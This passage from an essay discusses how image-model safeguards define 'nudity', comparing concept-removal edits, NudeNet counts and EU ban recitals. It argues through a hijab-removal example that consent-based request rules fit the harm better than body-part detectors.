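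The EU ban wouldn't prevent this either. Recital 12 defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae, which leaves out hair. The ban also doesn't cover a picture that replaces a dress with underwear, as long as no intimate parts show and the person isn't engaged in sexually explicit activity. Recital 16 preserves people's rights under national law to protect their image, privacy and dignity, so the victim may still have a remedy, which will vary by country.

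Developers make a similar choice of definition whenever they remove "nudity". An edit aimed only at that word mostly removes naked women, while a count of everything NudeNet marks as exposed includes bare feet. The legal list would give a third result. A low score under any of these definitions shows that the edit works for that definition, but not that the definition matches what people want protected.

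Consent makes the mismatch worse because it isn't visible in a picture. The same nude portrait is lawful or prohibited depending on whether the sitter explicitly agreed to its creation. An edit that removes nudity blocks it either way, along with anatomy drawings and nudes of imaginary people, which the ban doesn't cover. A developer may have good reasons to block them anyway, particularly in a product for children, but should present that as its own policy, not a legal requirement.

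Adding another concept to the removal list wouldn't fix the hijab case either. Removing "uncovered hair" would prevent most pictures of women, and removing "hijab" would leave the model unable to depict the women the safeguard is meant to protect. The wrong is changing how a real person has chosen to appear, which can't be detected from the finished picture alone. A rule about requests would fit the problem better. An assistant could decline to take clothing off a real person in a photograph without evidence of consent, whether the garment is a dress or a hijab. The rule would need exceptions, such as for people editing pictures of themselves, and developers should work those out with people who wear religious dress instead of relying on a detector's list of body parts.
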